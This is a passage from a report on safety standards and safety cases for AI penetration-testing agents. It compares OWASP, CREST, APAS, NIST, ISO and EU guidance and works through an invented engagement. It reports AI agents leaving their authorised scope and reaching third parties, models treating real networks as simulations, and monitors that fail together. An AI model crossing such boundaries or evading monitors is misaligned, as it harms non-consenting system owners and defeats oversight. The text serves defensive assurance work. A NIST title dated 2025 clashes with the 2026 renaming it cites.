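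Like OWASP's rule on irreversible actions, these classes miss the harm of reading sensitive data. Reading 20,000 customer records leaves the database unchanged, so it falls in the mildest class, read-only. APAS deals with this elsewhere by requiring the client and tester to declare limits on the data the agent may access and keep. An agent that exceeds a declared limit has gone out of scope, which invalidates the claim. This protection depends on the client and tester setting sensible limits.

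Several other provisions match the objections to APTS. The tester must declare how any group of agents fits together, and where clients' data goes when a model processes it. For the stronger claims, the evaluator must attack the agent with planted instructions and poisoned memory. The evaluator must also compare runs that the agent knows are evaluations with runs where it doesn't. A material difference in behaviour caps the strength of the claim. The incidents with Irregular's tests suggest this comparison will be difficult, because models there decided that real companies were simulated.

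Nobody can hold an APAS certificate yet. The Alliance has published only the core document, and APAS forbids certification until there is also an evaluator's guide, a register of requirements for each type of test and a technical format for the claims. The core document defines terms in detail, but the missing documents will contain most of the criteria for passing, including how many runs are enough, how much variation is too much and how to test a stop channel. APAS also applies only to single, bounded engagements, so one claim can't cover all the work of an agent that tests a network continuously, as at OWASP's L4.

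APAS has four lead authors, all of whom work for Terra Security, which sells AI penetration testing. One clause of APAS states that nobody may present a standard as neutral if a company in the market wrote or controls it. The Alliance sells no penetration tests as far as APAS indicates, and APAS requires a steward independent of any vendor, but the present text would be hard to call neutral under that clause. Terra Security's *AI Pentesting Guardrails* contrasts the company's agents, which need a person's approval before they write to a production database, with fully autonomous rivals. APAS forbids anyone to treat greater autonomy as a sign of better testing, a sensible rule that also suits a company selling supervised agents. APAS also forbids discounting good results because an agent worked alone, which suits Terra's rivals.

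### What each standard gives a client

| | OWASP's APTS | CREST's AI accreditation | The Alliance's APAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The platform and its controls | The firm and how it uses AI | The results of one tested configuration |
| Who checks | Anyone, including the platform's owner | CREST's assessment process | An evaluator independent of the seller, except for the weakest claims |
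| What a pass brings | A documented claim of conformance | Accreditation | A signed certificate for that configuration |
| What happens after a breach | Nothing from OWASP, though a client can enforce a contract | Complaints and disciplinary processes | The claim becomes invalid, and a public record shows its status |
| Position in late 2026 | Draft 0.1.0, open to anyone | Ten firms in the first group | No certificates possible yet |

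A client hiring a tester in December 2026 can therefore get an independent assessment only from CREST, and that assessment covers the firm. Without the missing APAS documents, the client could still combine the three standards by shortlisting accredited firms, writing the OWASP requirements that matter most for its network into the contract, and using the Alliance's questions about coverage and reproduction to review the report.

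The incidents earlier in 2026 would mostly have fallen outside all three standards because they happened during laboratory evaluations, not tests of a client's network. Many of the requirements address the same failures, though, and an evaluator could adopt them voluntarily.

APTS and APAS don't require a safety case, and CREST's descriptions of its accreditation don't mention one. APAS also forbids anyone to present its certification as an assurance that a system is safe to deploy. APTS requires a platform to have certain controls, but not an argument that those controls are enough for a particular network. The shop's agent could satisfy every requirement on scope and approval and still crash an old server with a query that the client had classed as harmless.

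The standards would supply good evidence for such an argument. OWASP's requirement to verify containment would support a containment argument, and the Alliance's record of a working stop would support part of a supervision argument. CREST's assessment provides some evidence about the people supervising. The standards offer little support for the behaviour argument, because APTS requires platform builders to treat the running agent as an untrusted component (MR-023). A client who accepts that requirement can't also base its safety case on the agent choosing to stay in scope.

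## How general AI risk guidance compares: NIST, ISO, the EU and the White House Accord

General AI guidance applies both to firms that sell AI penetration tests and to the developers that supply their models. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, followed that December. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety, dates from July 2025. The newest document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Of the four, only the EU's Code requires something close to a safety case, and that requirement applies to the model's developer, not the firm running the test.

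### NIST's framework and its unfinished overlays

NIST's framework lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve, under four functions:

- Govern (19 outcomes) is about the organisation itself. It should make particular people responsible for AI risks, train its staff and have policies for its suppliers.
- Map (18) is about understanding the system. The organisation records what the system is for, what it is made of, who could come to harm and how likely that is.
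- Measure (22) is about testing the system and monitoring it in use, with help from people who didn't build it.
- Manage (13) is about acting on the results. The organisation decides whether to go ahead, deals with the largest risks first and prepares to switch the system off.

Suppose a small testing firm applies the NIST framework to its agent. Under Govern, it makes the head of testing responsible for the agent. Under Map, it records that clients often share servers with companies that haven't agreed to a test. Under Measure, it runs the agent in simulations and counts how often it leaves the scope. Under Manage, it decides to use the agent only for clients who own their whole network. A firm that did this well would have most of the material for a safety case. But the framework prescribes no methods or pass marks, so a firm could also follow it by writing one vague sentence for each outcome.

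NIST's Measure 2.6 comes closest to requiring a safety case. The organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The organisation sets this tolerance itself, and the framework doesn't specify what form the demonstration should take.

Raftari finds NIST's categories useful but says that tests of highly capable agents need more operational detail, for example about the scope of a task, permission to use tools and channels between agents. NIST's project to develop AI overlays could supply some of it. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of AI overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super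 Intelligence Systems* (2025) still listed both as proposed use cases. The only draft overlay available was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI. The October update changed the name because President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to an unofficial wiki page titled *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, NIST has announced no timetable for revising the framework itself.

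Evaluators don't need to wait for the overlays. SP 800-53 already requires organisations to monitor and control traffic at the edge of a network (control SC-7) and to review changes to a system's configuration (CM-3). The open connection in Irregular's tests was the kind of ordinary network fault that SC-7 addresses.

### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation assesses its risks and its effects on people outside it, chooses controls, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls to consider. The organisation must write a statement of applicability justifying the controls it included and those it left out.

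An outside body can certify an organisation against the ISO standard, but NIST's framework doesn't provide for certification. A client can therefore ask a testing firm for its ISO certificate. The certificate is evidence that the firm assesses risks and acts on what it finds, but it doesn't cover how the firm's agent will behave on the client's network.

The statement of applicability justifies controls one at a time, whereas a safety case must include an argument that they are sufficient together. OpenAI could have justified each barrier around its ExploitGym agents separately, and the list wouldn't have shown that two of the barriers depended on the same package service.

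### The EU Code's Model Report

In the Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet its duties. Developers must comply with the Act, but they can do so without following the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and recall them begin on 2 August 2026. The July incidents at OpenAI and AISI came just before that date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such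 models.

A developer following the Code identifies the serious, large-scale risks from its model, estimates their probability and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. It sets the criteria in advance and must justify them. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that understate the model's ability or safeguards that people bypass. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must reduce them before going ahead.

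The company then sends a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed. In a safety case, the justification would be the argument and the conditions would be defeaters. Measure 7.3 requires the supporting evidence, including all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice is a useful protection, given that the transcripts OpenAI first selected for its outside reviewers covered only around 30% of the relevant activity.

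Measure 7.6 deals with the mistake AISI made in July, when it tested Mythos 5 under a judgement about earlier models. The developer must update the report if anything seriously undermines the justification. The Code's examples include new tools, a larger computing budget, a new use for the model, and an incident or near miss involving a similar model. A developer releasing a changed model must finish the update first. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

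The Model Report still differs from a safety case in the nuclear or offshore industries, where the regulator has to accept the case before the activity starts. The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. The Code does not require the Office to approve the model before release.

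The chapter also applies to models, not AI systems. A developer has to consider the software that others will foreseeably put around its model, but a firm that builds a penetration testing agent from somebody else's model normally has no duties under the chapter. The firm's client therefore gets at most a published summary of an argument about the model in general, with nothing about the harness or the network.

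Measure 3.5 of the Code could increase the number of risky tests because it requires developers, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Outside scrutiny is valuable, but AISI and Irregular were also running models without their usual safeguards when agents reached outsiders. The measure protects evaluators from retaliation as long as they don't intentionally disrupt the service, unlawfully access confidential user data or endanger the public. It doesn't specify how to contain the model, and a rule about evaluators' intentions is little help when an agent does something unintended.

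### Five questions for each document

Each question in the table comes from a failure in the year's incidents: Irregular's unchecked network, Anthropic's prompts that set no scope, the alert that didn't stop OpenAI's run, AISI's outdated judgement, and reliance on a contractor or shared service. Where the answer is no, the table gives the nearest clause, if there is one.

| Question | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Code, safety chapter | White House Accord |
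|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the boundary holds while the agent runs? | No. Monitoring in use (Measure 2.4) | No. Monitoring in operation (A.6.2.6) | No. Monitoring after release (3.5) | Partly. Controls against unintended access, with outside assessment (layers 1 and 3) |
| Scope enforced by machine? | No. A documented scope (Map 3.3) | No. Use as intended (A.9.4) | No. A written description of intended behaviour (7.1) | No. The company chooses its controls (layer 1) |
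| A named person able to stop the run? | Partly. Assigned responsibility for switching a system off (Manage 2.4) | No. Assigned roles (A.3.2) | Partly. Executives who own the risks and the response to incidents (8.1) | No. A team that sees to it that problems are fixed (layer 2) |
| Review when the model changes? | Partly. Change management (Manage 4.1) and monitoring of pre-trained models (Manage 3.2) | Yes. A new risk assessment after significant changes (8.2) | Yes. An updated Model Report (7.6) | No. General monitoring in training and deployment (layer 1) |
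| Checks on contractors and shared services? | Partly. Suppliers' risks and failures (Govern 6.1 and 6.2, Manage 3.1) | Partly. Shared responsibilities and suppliers (A.10.2 and A.10.3) | No. General cooperation (recital e) | No clause |

Unlike OWASP's standard, none of the documents requires a machine to enforce the scope. This is a serious gap for penetration testing, because agents' attention to a written scope can fade within a few turns. Raftari recommends giving every run a signed file that the harness can read, which lists the permitted targets, data and actions and sets an expiry date.

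The Accord handles the boundary better than the longer documents do. Each company promises to keep its models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Four of the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had already disclosed incidents of this kind. The commitment also covers training, which is when OpenAI's agents first misused the package service. But an assessment of whether the controls work could consist of a single visit, and an inspector who read only Irregular's plans would have concluded that the network was closed. Raftari argues that testers must check connections and credentials before and during every run.

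NIST's Manage 2.4 requires an organisation to have ways to disengage a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know that doing so is their job. OpenAI could have stopped its run on 27 June, but apparently nobody was clearly responsible for deciding to. Raftari would require a named person or role that approves the scope, knows how to observe the agent, has a practical way to stop it and is responsible for investigating afterwards.

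The supplier clauses would have prompted useful questions about Irregular. They would have helped less with the package service, which OpenAI ran itself. The problem there arose partly because supposedly separate agents shared the service, and none of the four documents includes guidance to check for that.

Adding up the answers for each document would be misleading, because an agent needs only one gap to get through. Raftari suggests rating a boundary by its weakest layer. If four layers score 0.9 and one scores 0.2, the average is 0.76, but the weakest-layer rating is 0.2. If each score is the probability that its layer holds, failures are independent, and every layer must hold, the chance that the boundary holds is 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.13.

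### Harm and permission

General guidance treats harm as a failure. The AI Act, for example, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This works well for a medical chatbot or a hiring tool, because nobody wants the tool to hurt anyone. In a penetration test, however, the client pays for the agent to break in and accepts that something may stop working.

Suppose a testing firm compares two actions. Proving a flaw on the client's old server has a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost $50,000, so the expected harm is $1,000. Looking around another company's empty server would cost that company perhaps $50 in staff time. The first action would rank higher in a risk register, but the client has authorised it, and the second could be a crime.

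Raftari proposes a rule for each action that includes permission. In slightly simplified notation, it is

Allow(*a*) = [*a* is a permitted action] × [its target is a permitted system] × [its risk is below *τ*] × [the authorisation is still valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so one false statement blocks the action. The threshold *τ* is the most risk the client accepts. The agent may test the old server if *τ* is $2,000 but not if it is $500, even though the server is in scope. It may not test the neighbour's server at any value of *τ*. General guidance helps mostly with the third bracket, while the other three depend on the rules of engagement.

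An organisation can account for permission when it applies the general documents, but it has to think of this itself. Under NIST's Map function, for example, it could define the intended use as contact with systems in scope, so that any other contact counts as a failure, even if it is harmless. In the Gemini incidents, by contrast, Google had not thought the break-ins warranted disclosure, partly because they caused no harm, even though the three organisations had not given permission.

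The Accord's phrase "unintended ways" is closer to describing a lack of permission than to describing harm. But it seems to refer to the developer's intentions, whereas a penetration test depends on the system owner's consent. A developer might intend an attack on a third party who never agreed to it.

### Approval by developers and governments

A testing firm may need a developer's approval to use the strongest hacking models. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI offers its most advanced cyber models to selected security companies. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the risks of more capable models.

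Restricting access reduces the number of people who can misuse a model and lets the developer identify customers and cut them off, but it doesn't establish that any particular test is safe. Developers trusted both AISI and Irregular to run models without the usual safeguards. A safety case can use the developer's approval as evidence about who is using the model, but it needs separate evidence about the network.

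Governments have also begun to review models before release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review system in the United States (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Such a review could reveal a dangerous capability before criminals can use it. But *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential. A client can't rely on results it hasn't seen or on tests with unpublished methods. The government's own hacking tests would also need containment, as AISI's experience shows.

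The June order may be more useful for handling the vulnerabilities that agents find. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports that the order instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry. Its members would coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. Joining is voluntary. The clearinghouse could help software makers fix flaws sooner after agents find them, but attackers would want to steal its collection of unfixed flaws.

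The Accord goes further than the June order on the developers' own controls. It commits each company to technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The original page had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

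- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

The Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and they may start a month before the minimum standards exist. Starting early might be useful if the auditors help expose weak standards, but they could then end up judging rules they helped write. The standards are internal to each company, so six companies could adopt six different minimums, though the signatories have agreed to meet regularly and work on shared ones.

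According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the Accord isn't legally binding and has no penalties, supervising agency, government certification or detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits, so they would benefit from stricter rules, but their concern is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one.

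The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this freedom of choice as a way to avoid the problems of government licensing. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise. This would be easiest where the promise is specific, because a regulator could show that a company hired no auditor by 31 December but would struggle to show that its controls weren't "robust".

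How much access auditors get will probably determine how useful the audits are. OpenAI limited its outside reviewers to seven questions, whereas Anthropic gave METR much broader access. The Accord sets no minimum level of access. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the Accord's four layers don't mention publishing them, so a penetration testing client may never see them.

### What general guidance does better

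The strongest reason to use the general documents is that several of the year's failures were organisational. For example, OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board that one of its teams had seen in May. They wouldn't have learned of it from a scope check on each command. The Code's Measure 8.1 addresses this kind of failure more directly. One way to comply is to make an executive responsible for monitoring risk but not for research or products, so that whoever raises the alarm isn't also running the experiment that would be stopped. Measure 8.3 describes signs of a healthy organisation, including reporting channels that staff use and managers who act on the reports.

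Some of the general documents also have legal force. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law. The EU is one of them, and its power to recall a model is much stronger than any action OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance can take against a careless seller. The Accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

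The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July, so its limit would have expired by 29 July, the day before it published. It is debatable whether all of these incidents counted as serious breaches and whether the duty covered the unreleased models. Because the deadlines start at discovery, they also don't address incidents that go unnoticed, as Anthropic's January incident did for seven months. The Code does, however, require developers to look for incidents,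 for example in media and police reports.

Broad guidance is also useful because one management system can cover client data protection, staff training and supplier selection, which a testing firm has to handle whether or not it uses agents. National Law Review argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. That is a good reason not to write a particular product or network design into law, but a weaker objection to the five questions in the table, because whoever runs an agent will need to know whether the boundary is closed and who can stop the run, whatever the model.

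The legal powers also depend on having enough staff to use them. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who led the drafting recommended that the Commission's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. They suggested regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Models improve faster than that, as AISI found with Zero Energy, so an evaluator or testing firm will have to review its own arguments much more often than the EU reviews the Code.

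## A safety case for one penetration test, built step by step

A client can put requirements from the standards into a contract, but it still needs an argument that they are enough for its own network. The example below is invented, and so are its numbers unless a source is named. A company sells dressings, gloves and other supplies to 60 hospitals, whose staff order through its web application. Some hospitals' stock systems also place orders automatically. The company's developers try out changes on a duplicate of the application, called the staging copy. The company hires a testing firm to attack the live application and the staging copy with an AI agent, in about 40 runs from Monday 11 to Friday 15 January 2027.

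The engagement is small, but hospitals depend on the live application and connect their own systems to it, and they haven't agreed to a test.

### The top claim and its setting

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments and found that many leave the standard for "acceptable" vague. The top claim here therefore includes four limits that someone can check on Friday evening.

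- Claim 0: this agent can test the application and its staging copy from Monday to Friday with an acceptably small chance of breaking any of these limits:
  - No request reaches a system outside the scope.
  - The live application loses at most ten minutes of service.
  - The agent opens at most one real hospital's record.
  - Nothing the agent created remains after 18:00 on Friday.

The method for defining the setting comes from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads and weather, in which it may drive itself. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that defend networks. It limits the systems an agent may act on, the hours it may work, the sensitivity of the data it may handle and the actions it may take. Kang, Yun and Choi tried the method only on two imagined accidents, but the same four limits suit an attacking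 agent equally well.

| | Staging copy | Live application |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | One web address, its server and its database | One web address |
| Hours | Monday to Wednesday, 09:00–17:00 | Thursday and Friday, 13:00–16:00, after the morning's orders |
| Data | Invented records | Two dummy hospital accounts |
| Allowed without asking | Scanning, reading, and exploits within a plan the tester has approved | Slow scanning and reading |
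| Needs approval each time | Deleting anything | Any proof of a flaw |
| Forbidden | Contact with any other system | Changing or deleting data, running commands on the server |

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for AI agents, makes a similar split. It lets an agent delete things on a staging system with a person's approval and blocks all deletion on the live one.

Five claims support Claim 0. The firm gathers the evidence in the order of Raftari's assurance cycle: anticipate the risks, constrain the agent, verify the constraints, watch the run and intervene, then learn and reauthorise. Each stage must produce the evidence needed to start the next, so the agent can't start on Monday if verification is unfinished. The claims also overlap with Raftari's Boundary Assurance Stack, whose five layers are an enforceable scope with a safe way to give up, minimal tools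 and credentials, independent containment, monitoring, and response. Raftari calls the stack conceptual and hasn't tested it. The stack has no layer for the agent's own good behaviour, which is a separate claim in this safety case and the weakest of the five.

### Permission

- Claim 1: everyone whose systems the agent may touch has agreed to the test, and the harness enforces exactly what they agreed to.
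  - Evidence 1.1: the supplier's managing director and the hosting company have signed the rules of engagement.
  - Evidence 1.2: two people, working separately, have confirmed who owns each address.
  - Evidence 1.3: the harness refused to start when a tester gave it a main target outside the scope.
  - Defeater 1.4: a scope covering every address under the supplier's domain name would include its help desk, which another company runs.
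  - Answer 1.4: the scope lists complete addresses, and the harness rejects wildcards.

Evidence 1.3 is needed because a harness that is supposed to check every action against the scope may still fail to check the main target. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) reports this failure in NeuroSploit, a harness that loads its scope from a digitally signed permit with an expiry date. In the tests, NeuroSploit rejected an altered permit and one signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired one, and dropped an unauthorised machine from its list of targets. But when the main target was outside the permit, NeuroSploit scanned it anyway and logged the action as allowed. All 312 of its automated software tests had passed. dos Santos, who develops NeuroSploit, published the failure and marked the harness down for it.

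NeuroSploit's permit is signed with a secret that the client and the tester share, so either could have written it. Dos Santos recommends signing with a key that only the client holds, which prevents the testing firm from widening the scope by itself, even by accident.

### Containment

- Claim 2: whatever the agent does, its traffic reaches only the systems in scope.
  - Evidence 2.1: three barriers stand between the agent and everything else. The harness checks each destination against the signed scope. A firewall on separate equipment drops traffic to any other address. A monitor beyond the firewall cuts the connection if it sees such traffic.
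  - Evidence 2.2: before the engagement, a second agent tried 300 times to get past each barrier on its own and never succeeded. Testers repeat a short version every morning.
  - Defeater 2.3: the agent might take over the staging server and send traffic from there, where none of the three barriers applies.
  - Answer 2.3: a firewall around the staging server blocks all outgoing connections. On the live application every proof needs approval, and the testers approve none that runs commands on the server.
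  - Defeater 2.4: the staging copy may contain working passwords for the hospitals' stock systems.
  - Answer 2.4: the supplier replaces them with dummy passwords, connects the copy to a simulated stock system, and searches it for leftovers.
  - Defeater 2.5: one mistake could defeat all three barriers together.

Defeater 2.3 is specific to penetration testing. A laboratory sandbox has to keep the agent inside, but here the client wants the agent to break into a machine outside the sandbox. If the agent succeeds, it gains whatever access that machine has, so the containment argument has to cover the target's connections as well as the agent's.

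Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that a system's design enforces from limits that are supposed to lie in the model, such as a trained refusal. A refusal from a filter around the model counts as a design limit. Claim 2 uses only design limits, which people can inspect and attack before the test. If 300 attempts to get past a barrier all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it lets through fewer than one attempt in 100, provided later attempts resemble the ones the firm tried.

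### Three barriers and one shared mistake

The three barriers' failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. In that case, if each barrier fails in one run in 100, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of runs, or one in a million. Over 100,000 runs the firm would expect 0.1 such failures.

Independence means that the failure of one barrier makes the failure of the others no more likely. That isn't true here, because all three barriers work from the same list of addresses. If somebody mistypes one digit, the harness permits the wrong address, the firewall passes the traffic and the monitor sees nothing unusual. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that a shared cause defeats every barrier from the chance that they fail separately.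 For three barriers that each fail with probability *q*, with a share *β* of those failures coming from a common cause, the chance that all three fail is approximately

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)³

With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.05, the shared part is 0.0005 and the separate part is less than 0.000001. The total is about one in 2,000, which raises the expected number of failures in 100,000 runs from 0.1 to about 50. The table shows how strongly the result depends on *β*.

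| Share of failures with a common cause | All three barriers fail | Expected in 100,000 runs | Chance of at least one in this engagement's 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 run in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.004% |
| 1% | 1 run in about 10,000 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1 run in about 2,000 | 50 | 2% |
| 50% | 1 run in about 200 | 500 | 18% |

Adding barriers hardly helps once they share a common cause of failure. With *β* at 5%, two barriers fail together in about one run in 1,700, and adding the third improves this only to one in 2,000. A fourth barrier that used the same list would make almost no difference. Making each barrier ten times as reliable would give one in 20,000, a useful improvement but still 50 times worse than the one in a million calculated by multiplying the original barriers' failure rates. The easiest improvement is to remove the shared cause.

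Nobody has measured *β* for these barriers, and 5% may be optimistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on AI agents' actions fail together, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Each model missed about half of the actions that the other missed.

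Some of this overlap may come from actions that are hard for any judge, but Yang couldn't determine how much. For a safety case, the cause matters less than the fact that a second language model added far less than its own score suggested. In another comparison, extra rules cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught no further actions that three language models had let through. A vendor's accuracy figure for one check is therefore poor evidence of what that check adds to the others.

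The combination of rules and a model did well, but the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for. The experiment also didn't include anyone trying to get past the checks, and a penetration testing agent is good at finding gaps in rules.

People make correlated mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failures.

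The firm can answer Defeater 2.5 by making the barriers substantively different. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests barriers that depend on different technologies, signals and power sources.

- Answer 2.5: the supplier's own network staff write the firewall's address list from their inventory, without seeing the firm's. A script compares the two lists, and any difference prevents the test from starting. The supplier controls the firewall through an account that the firm can't use. The monitor reads network traffic, while the harness reads the agent's commands.

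The firm might hope that this reduces *β* to about 1%, but it has no measurement to support this, so the approver should see the 5% row. The table's last column is also calculated as if runs were independent. A mistyped address stays wrong in every run until somebody notices it, so the 50 failures expected in 100,000 runs might all come from one or two bad weeks. The firm therefore tests the boundary every morning, which limits a new mistake to about a day's runs.

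### Supervision

- Claim 3: a tester will notice harm that builds up over minutes and will stop it in time.
  - Evidence 3.1: in 20 drills, testers stopped the agent within two minutes 19 times.
  - Evidence 3.2: two separate controls can stop the agent, one in the harness and one at the supplier's firewall. Testers use both every morning.
  - Defeater 3.3: a tired reviewer may approve whatever the agent asks.
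  - Answer 3.3: the harness sends at most 12 requests an hour, two testers take turns every two hours, and a colleague plants dangerous requests to check that they refuse them.
  - Defeater 3.4: a real criminal could attack that week, and the supplier's staff might think it was the agent.
  - Answer 3.4: all the agent's traffic comes from one address. Staff treat any other suspicious traffic as real.

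Raftari's test of supervision compares the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time people need to prevent it. Suppose an alert takes a minute to appear, a tester needs 50 seconds to understand it, and the stop takes ten seconds. That two-minute response is quick enough to limit an outage or to stop an agent that is gradually slowing the site down, but not to prevent the deletion of a database table, which takes less than a second. Claim 3 therefore covers only slow harms. For fast ones, the harness must either forbid the action or hold it until a person decides whether to allow it.

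Kang and colleagues propose treating oversight as the probability that a qualified person intervenes within a set time. The 20 drills give an estimate of 95%, but a sample that small is consistent with anything from 76% to 99%. The testers also knew that drills were likely, so the true probability during routine work could be lower.

The research on approvals supports the cap in Answer 3.3. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 400 people reviewing code written by AI agents and found that they approved more as they gained experience, though better code could explain part of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of 290 reports about AI agents handling files. Many of these users had switched to approving everything automatically to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In other reports, the prompt showed a command without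 explaining what it would do to the user's files. At 12 requests an hour, a tester has five minutes for each, and the harness shows the expected effect beside the exact command.

Careful reviewers also disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people judged which of 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The supplier and the firm should therefore use examples to agree before Monday on what counts as dangerous, so that the answer doesn't depend on who is on duty.

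Each approval must also cover only one action. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the software ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact command and makes the approval expire. If a tester approves reading the database's version number, the agent can't use that approval later to read customers' records.

### Behaviour

- Claim 4: the agent will rarely try to leave the scope, and will report a dead end instead of looking for a way round it.
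  - Evidence 4.1: the firm gave the agent 30 practice tasks that it could complete only by breaking the scope. It broke the scope in three.
  - Evidence 4.2: the harness repeats the scope before every action.
  - Defeater 4.3: the model's provider might switch to another version during the week.
  - Answer 4.3: the harness records which model answered each call, and halts if it changes.
  - Defeater 4.4: the agent may behave differently on a real company's network.
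  - Answer 4.4: no safe test could settle this, so no other claim may depend on Claim 4.

The practice tasks follow the design of *ScopeBench* (2026). Each of its 30 tasks places the answer outside the scope, so an agent that finds it must have crossed the boundary. The benchmark also runs every task without a scope to check that the agent has the skill to succeed, because an incompetent agent would otherwise look obedient. An agent can also cross the boundary without finding the answer, so the number of answers found is a minimum count of violations. A language model reviews the remaining runs for such attempts.

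Three violations in 30 tasks is a rate of 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 26%. The earlier figure of 2% for the engagement assumed that the agent tries to leave in every run. If it tries in 10% of runs, the chance that it both tries and gets past all three barriers falls to about 0.2%, or about 0.5% at the top of the range. Dead-end tasks probably provoke more attempts than ordinary work, which would make these estimates too high, but Defeater 4.4 is a reason they could be too low.

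The agent's written rules also have to cover a hostile or misleading target. *ATOBench* (2026), which tests how agents check their findings when a target returns false information, has useful rules for this. Agents must treat every page, message and document from the target as evidence and never as instructions. They also mustn't give up merely because they read on a page that the system is secure or already tested. The supplier's application displays product descriptions written by manufacturers, so text from strangers will reach the agent even if nobody is attacking it.

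Defeater 4.3 happened to Yang during the experiment on checks. Yang had asked for one model, but the service supplied a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had answered. Without that field, the published results would have described the wrong model.

### Recovery

- Claim 5: if the agent damages the live application, the supplier can restore it within the ten-minute limit, and can find and remove everything the agent created.
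  - Evidence 5.1: the supplier's engineers rehearsed a full restoration in seven minutes.
  - Evidence 5.2: the harness lists every account, file and connection the agent creates, and a tester ticks off each removal.
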